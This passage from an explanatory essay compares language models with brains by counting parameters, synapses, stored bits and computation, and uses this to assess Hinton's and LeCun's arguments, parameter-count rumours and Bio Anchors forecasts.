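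The model still gave some of the forgotten statements a higher probability than before it learned them, even though it could no longer answer questions about them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that a model's recall of old facts collapsed when researchers trained it only on new ones, then recovered as the same training continued. The new training had shifted the model's internal representations of all the old facts together, which hid the facts without erasing them. A recall test can therefore underestimate what a network has stored, as Landauer's tests may have done for people.

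### Wiring also stores information

The estimate of 4.7 bits leaves out any information in the pattern of connections. An axon can reach only a small part of the brain, so specifying its target takes fewer than the roughly 36 bits needed to pick out one neuron among 86 billion. If a new synapse could connect to any of 1,000 nearby neurons, the choice of neuron could add at most about 10 bits, roughly twice the estimate for the synapse's strength.

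A language model's developer usually fixes its connections before training, but a weight of zero has the same effect as a missing connection. The measured bits per parameter therefore include anything the model stores by switching connections off. The brain's 4.7 bits per synapse don't include information stored in whether a synapse exists.

A synapse's location on a neuron also matters. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* that parts of a neuron's branches can process their inputs almost independently. In simulations, a human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex could produce about 25 separate local electrical spikes at once, compared with 14 for a similar rat neuron. A formula that accounts for both these parts and the number of synapses gives the human neuron about ten times the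 memory capacity of a similar rodent neuron. Two brains with the same number of synapses could therefore have different capacities.

### How large a network does it take to imitate one neuron?

A cortical neuron is much more complicated than a unit in an artificial network. To measure how much more, Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), includes their well-known 2021 paper on this work.

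The training data covered more than 200 hours of simulated time, with random pulses arriving at synapses all over the neuron. The network had to predict whether the neuron would fire in each millisecond. The researchers first tried the method on a much simpler model of a neuron, which adds up recent inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A network with a single middle unit imitated it almost perfectly.

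The detailed neuron required a network with five to eight layers. One successful network had seven layers, each with 128 channels, and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose effect depends on the local voltage and therefore on the activity of neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one middle layer was enough.

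This result is good evidence that a neuron does more computation than an artificial unit, but it doesn't show that a neuron stores as much as a seven-layer network. Beniaguev points out that learning in a real neuron would mainly change the first layer of the imitation, where the synapses are. The later layers represent how the neuron combines its inputs, which is largely fixed, although other forms of learning might change it too.

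The size of the imitation also depends heavily on its design, and Beniaguev describes that size as an upper bound. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) imitated the same simulated neuron, which has 1,278 inputs, with far fewer parameters. Its design keeps track of recent inputs, as a real neuron does, using a small set of values that fade over time. All the networks below predicted the neuron's firing about equally well.

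| Imitating network | Parameters | Parameters per input |
|---|---|---|
| Layered network (Beniaguev) | about 10 million | 7,800 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 208 |
| Leaky memory neuron (Spieler and colleagues) | 53,000 | 41 |
| Leaky memory neuron with inputs grouped into branches | 8,000 | 6 |

The neuron was the same each time, but the number of parameters fell more than a thousandfold, so these figures can't be used to convert synapses into parameters. They also come from a simulated rat neuron, and Shapira and colleagues report that networks of a given size imitate human neurons less accurately than rat ones.

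### Reused weights and the brain's other work

A dense language model applies every weight in its layers to each token. When it reads a text of 1,000 tokens, it uses each of those weights 1,000 times, and it can process all the positions at once. A brain also reuses its synapses over time, but each synapse connects only two particular neurons. If the brain needs the same operation in several places at once, it needs a separate set of synapses for each.

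Suppose a network detects a shape with 10,000 weights and applies them at 1,000 places in an image. A brain with a separate detector for each place would need 10 million synapses to hold the same information. Beniaguev notes that the cortex contains many copies of similar circuits, which serve different purposes in different regions. Some of the brain's synapses may therefore duplicate what others store, but nobody knows how many.

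The brain also has to move the body, process sights, sounds and touch, and regulate functions such as breathing. Damage to one region often removes particular abilities and leaves others intact, so much of the brain's tissue is specialized. If only a tenth of its synapses stored the kind of knowledge found in text, its advantage in physical capacity would fall from 130 times to 13. The share is unknown and may not be fixed, since knowing what a lemon is presumably involves areas for sight and taste as well as language.

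### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test would teach people and a model the same new material and score them in the same way. The material could be sentences written after the model's training ended. Both would study each sentence the same number of times, and the model would learn them through changes to its weights. The testers would then remove the text, so people couldn't reread it and the model couldn't read it in its context window. Both would learn other material before the test, because a useful memory has to survive later learning. A second group of people and a copy of the model would take the same test without studying the sentences, to show how many answers could be guessed.

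The testers could then convert both scores into bits with the formula that Brady and colleagues used for pictures. Suppose a person and a model each study 600 sentences, then see each one paired with a new sentence and pick the one they studied. If the person gets 90 percent right, the formula gives about 11.4 bits per sentence, or 6,800 bits in total. If the model gets 99 percent right, it gives about 14.9 bits per sentence, or 8,900 in total. The model makes a tenth as many mistakes but has stored only about 30 percent more information.

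Most direct comparisons of people and models do not remove the text before testing memory of it. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while every model could repeat 20. But the models still had the digits in their context windows, which is like letting people keep their notes. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) also tested memory for text in the context. Models made some human-like mistakes when asked to recognize words, such as accepting a related word that had not been on the list, but their recall was almost perfect.

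*What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023) comes closer to a fair comparison of people and neural networks. Researchers taught artificial languages to networks using the same examples, order, tasks and feedback that human learners had received, then gave them the same tests of memory and generalization. Both people and networks benefited when the languages had a systematic structure, in which parts of an expression correspond to parts of its meaning. However, the study did not estimate how many bits the people or networks had stored.

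The closest comparison for memory in the weights is *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023). Orhan trained 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. After a single exposure, nearly all the models could distinguish these sentences from new ones with very high accuracy, and all of them did better than people had in a similar 1967 experiment by the psychologist Roger Shepard. The models did almost as well when the new sentence was a paraphrase of the old one or differed by a single word.

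Recall was harder. Given the first half of a sentence, the models could not reliably complete it after one exposure, but most could after three. Orhan then continued training one 6-billion-parameter model on news articles. Its recall fell sharply within about ten updates and then declined more slowly, while recognition lasted much better. After 100,000 updates, it could still recall some of the sentences almost perfectly. Studies have found that people who learned Spanish at school similarly forget quickly at first, then retain some of their knowledge for a long time.

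The comparison with people still favours the models in some ways. Orhan tuned the training settings to get the best memory scores, while Shepard's participants had no such help. Orhan also counted a model as recognizing a sentence if the model's loss was lower on that sentence than on the new one. This direct measurement may detect traces too faint for a person to notice in their own memory. But Shepard's sentences were shorter and simpler, which probably made the task easier for people.

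Even a fair test of this kind would measure how much people and models learn from the same study session, not the most they could store. Morris and colleagues found that limit for networks by filling them with random strings. This wouldn't work for people, because at Landauer's rate of two bits per second, filling 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits would take more than seven million years of continuous study.

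## Does a model's size relative to the brain tell us how capable it is?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have both compared the number of connections in a language model with the number in a brain. Hinton concluded that the models may learn better than people do, while LeCun thinks they lack something even a cat has.

### Hinton's argument about learning

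Hinton made his argument in several interviews in 2023, after he left Google. The best known was on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. His words there, which Digital Scholarship quotes, amount to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections, while the human brain has about 100 trillion.
2. A chatbot nevertheless knows far more than any person.
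3. It therefore probably has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

The first premise is roughly right as a count, although a parameter and a synapse are different things. The second depends on what we mean by "know". *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reported Hinton's view that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. This is plausible for facts that people can put into words, given Landauer's low estimate of what a person remembers. But the brain also needs connections for skills such as walking on ice or recognizing a friend's voice. If only 1 percent of its synapses held the kind of knowledge a chatbot can state, a person would have about a trillion connections for it, about as many as the chatbot has.

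The chatbot would still know more facts, and the simplest explanation is that it has read far more. Developers train the largest models on about 10¹³ words or tokens, while a person encounters perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, according to Mordecki. The model therefore reads at least 10,000 times as much. If it knows 1,000 times as many facts, it has learned at most a tenth as much per word. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because a large collection of text repeats facts many times. Hinton's premises concern only the ability to store a lot in few connections, which is a different strength from learning a lot from few examples.

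Hamilton reports Hinton's reply to the charge that neural networks learn inefficiently. Hinton argued that a model like GPT-4, once trained, can learn new things very quickly, much as a professional physicist understands a new experimental result faster than a school pupil does. Orhan's experiments partly support him, since models recognized most new sentences after a single exposure. But the physicist also needed far less text than the model to become an expert. Hinton's reply shows that a model can learn efficiently after training, but not that the training itself was efficient. And when a chatbot learns from examples in a prompt, its parameters don't change, so this kind of learning is little evidence of how knowledge gets into them.

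In a February 2026 interview on the podcast *StarTalk*, Hinton described the difference more cautiously, saying that models and brains solve "slightly different problems" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). The brain has many connections but only two or three billion seconds of life to learn in, so it must learn as much as possible from each experience. A language model has few connections and thousands of times more experience, and backpropagation is very good at fitting a lot of knowledge into those connections. Hinton considers this one reason to think that the brain may learn in some other way.

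In an interview with AIhub, he made a similar comparison using eye fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes take in a scene. He counted each fixation as one training example.

| Learner | Connections | Examples | Connections per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 trillion synapses | 10 billion fixations in a lifetime | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion parameters | 33 trillion tokens | 0.05 |

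If the brain and a language model face such different problems, neither learning method is simply better. Hinton told Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that if the brain's method differs from backpropagation, it might allow faster learning.

Hinton still makes the original comparison, however. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture he gave in Australia in January, reports him as saying that GPT-5 has about 1 percent as many connections as a brain but knows thousands of times more. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size. In the lecture, Hinton attributed the difference to models' ability to share what they learn. Ten thousand copies of a model can each read a different part of the internet and then average the changes to their parameters, so that every copy benefits from all the reading. This gives models an advantage over people, who have to pass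 on knowledge a sentence at a time. But the advantage comes from having more experience, so it doesn't show that a model learns more from the same experience.

### LeCun's cat

LeCun made his comparison in February 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes his calculation for a house cat:

800 million neurons × 2,000 synapses each = 1.6 trillion synapses

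According to a rumour at the time, GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. LeCun said the largest models might therefore be the size of a cat's brain, and asked why they weren't as smart as a cat. A cat can remember, understand the physical world and plan complex actions. He concluded that AI researchers were still missing "something conceptually big".

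The estimate of the cat's synapses depends heavily on the number assumed per neuron. Stone's figure of 7,000 would give the cat 5.6 trillion synapses, and its advantage could then come from size alone. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, added that cats can't summarize the news. One of his readers pointed out that much of a cat's brain does work that a language model doesn't have to do, such as coordinating its legs. If anything, this objection supports LeCun's conclusion, because it leaves the cat even fewer synapses for memory and planning.

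Hinton and LeCun both treat a parameter as roughly equal to a synapse, and both attribute any difference in ability that size doesn't explain to how the system learns or works. They reach opposite conclusions because Hinton looks at general knowledge and LeCun at physical skill. Each would reach the other's conclusion if he used the other's test. A model the size of a cat's brain can answer questions about law, which no cat can do, so by LeCun's reasoning the model would have the better design. A model with 1 percent of a person's connections can't clear a table, so by Hinton's reasoning it would have no advantage over a person to explain.

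Hinton and LeCun also disagree about how much experience language models have compared with people. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes a 2026 talk in which LeCun estimated that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. He said that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much through vision, which works out to about 1.6 megabytes per second at 12 waking hours a day. By his count, a language model has about as much experience as a small child, while by Hinton's it has thousands of times more than a person. If people instead take in 10 bits per second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, the child has absorbed only about 80 megabytes. Counting bytes overstates what a child could learn from video, because video is highly repetitive, but counting words or seconds leaves out most of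 what the child sees.

LeCun still held his view in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation in which he said that current AI systems don't come close to animals, at least in understanding the physical world and in planning. His claim about planning has become harder to defend since GPT-6 Astra completed its attacks on AISI's simulated company network. But that is a task on a computer, and LeCun's examples of what is missing are household robots and fully self-driving cars.

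### The predicted models with 100 trillion parameters

For about two years, many people believed that GPT-4 would have as many parameters as the brain has connections, 100 trillion. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, an essay by a blogger who helped to spread this rumour, traces it to an August 2021 article in *Wired*. In it, Andrew Feldman, the head of the AI chip company Cerebras, said he had gathered from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. A month later, the blogger stated the number as fact in a headline.

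Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied it soon afterwards, and the blogger published a correction in April 2022. But after ChatGPT came out that November, pictures comparing GPT-3 with a much larger GPT-4 spread faster than before. Two of them reached 5 million views on Twitter. A January 2023 post, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, said GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy". Futurism reported that Altman called the figure "complete bullshit" in an interview that month. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March without giving its size. If the later rumour of 1.76 trillion parameters is right, the earlier one was too high by a factor of 57.

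In October 2023, TIME's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) suggested that, at the rate models were then growing, AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years, which means before October 2028. Models are still far smaller than that. The largest open model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. That growth amounts to doubling every 18 months, and at that rate open models would reach 100 trillion parameters in about 2034.

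Closed models may be larger. *AI Scaling Race 2026* (정상록, 2026) reported in April that Elon Musk's company xAI was training two models, with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Even starting from 10 trillion, growth at the same rate would take another five years. *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026) cites an estimate of about 5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but describes it as unconfirmed. The estimate comes from the website of Alan Thompson, who tracks model sizes and says such figures may be off by up to a factor of two.

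Growth slowed because developers found better uses for their money. In April 2023 Altman said that the era of ever larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (Fortune, 2023). He compared the race for parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which stalled. The Decoder lists some of the reasons for the slowdown, including Chinchilla's finding that smaller models trained on more text make better use of the same compute, and the practice of letting models reason for longer before they answer. Models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026 while staying at a few percent of the predicted size.

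### Forecasts based on the brain's computation

A more careful way to use the brain as a yardstick is to estimate how much computation it performs. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts with the number of synapses and the number of impulses that reach each one per second. It then assumes a number of arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each impulse:

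(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 impulses per second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second

The highest result is 10,000 times the lowest. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10²¹. He also stressed that a fast enough computer would still need the right software, which might be much harder to create.

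With his range, we can compare a model with a brain without counting connections. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so their brain would have performed between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 10¹¹ operations to process a token, or two per active parameter.

| Measure | Human brain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Operations per second in use | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | about 10¹³, at 100 tokens per second |
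| Operations while learning | 10²² to 10²⁶ in 30 years | about 10²⁵ |

The model is much smaller than the brain by the first measure, at the bottom of the brain's range by the second, and above the middle of the range by the third. Whether a model has reached "brain size" therefore depends on the measure and on where in its range we place the brain. Google's PaLM had passed the middle of the third range, 10²⁴ operations, by 2022, when it still got more than 40 percent of school-level math problems wrong.

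Ajeya Cotra used such figures to forecast when AI would transform the world. Her 2020 report, usually known as "Bio Anchors", asked how much training compute such a system would need and when developers would be able to afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains the method and looks back at the results. Some of Cotra's estimates, or "anchors", started from the brain's computing power and assumed that the system had to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years, since longer tasks require more computation per training example. Another counted all the computation animal brains have done over the course of evolution. The anchors differed by a factor of more than 10¹⁰. Cotra took a weighted average of them, and her forecast centred on the 2050s.

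That date now looks much too late to most forecasters. Cotra herself moved it to 2040 in 2022, and by early 2026 most estimates in the debate ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Her report had given less than a 10 percent chance to a date as early as the middle of that range. The main error was in how quickly developers would learn to get more out of the same compute:

| | Bio Anchors | Later data |
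|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time for a trillionfold increase at that rate | 22 years | 12 years |

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one analysis of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative system. She wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on this part of her forecast than on any other. When the researcher John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

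Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, didn't trust her anchors and expected a new method to make them irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change has happened yet, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that her elaborate model really depended on one or two uncertain numbers. He mostly meant the falling price of computing, but the criticism turned out to apply very well to her estimate of progress in algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought the forecast was overconfident because it treated growth rates as fixed numbers instead of ranges.

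The brain figures contributed less to the forecast's error. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast would hardly change if it used only the human brain and tasks lasting hours to days. This doesn't show that the figures were right, because the corrected forecasts are for future dates. And if algorithms improve threefold every year, the compute needed for a given ability falls about 700-fold in six years, so a fixed property of the brain can't mark the point at which that ability appears.

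### Will human-level abilities appear at brain size?

People sometimes combine the two claims about size. They reason that because abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and a brain with 100 trillion connections has human abilities, a model should acquire those abilities when it reaches 100 trillion parameters. *How will AI change the world?*, the investment firm Hg's account of a 2025 event, shows how easy it is to make this inference. It reports a talk by the AI researcher Tim Rocktäschel, who said that models had already reached the level of a "not very bright adult". The account adds that they were "just 50x away" from the brain's connectivity. If models had already reached that level, they did so without matching the brain's connectivity.

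The abilities of current models are strong evidence against a single threshold at the size of the brain. If there were one, models would lack most human abilities until they reached that size, then gain them together. But models with a few trillion parameters or fewer can pass university-level exams, write complex software and, as Mordecki says of his own field, prove mathematicians' theorems. They gained these abilities one after another, and the size needed for them has kept falling, while machines still struggle with some things that a ten-year-old finds easy.

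Comparisons between animals give some support to the idea that size indicates capability. Primates with more neurons generally solve problems better. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so nothing about its size suggests that it crossed a special threshold.

The pattern does not hold between more distantly related species. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Counting only neurons in the cortex does not restore the pattern, because the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion in its neocortex, roughly twice the usual human figure. Ravens do about as well as chimpanzees on some tests of planning and self-control, though their brains weigh less than a twentieth as much. Birds pack their neurons much more densely than mammals do, which explains part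 of this result but also shows that size can be a poor guide to ability when brain designs differ.

A honeybee has about a million neurons and, by a very rough estimate, a billion synapses in the part of its brain that handles learning and memory. Qwen3-0.6B has fewer parameters than that part has synapses. It answers about half the questions on MMLU correctly but can't navigate as a bee does when it returns to its hive.

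Differences among people are just as hard to reconcile with a size threshold. The correlation between brain volume and intelligence test scores is only about 0.2 to 0.3, so volume accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. A young child's cortex has more synapses than an adult's, because the brain removes many of them during the years when the child learns to read, calculate and plan.
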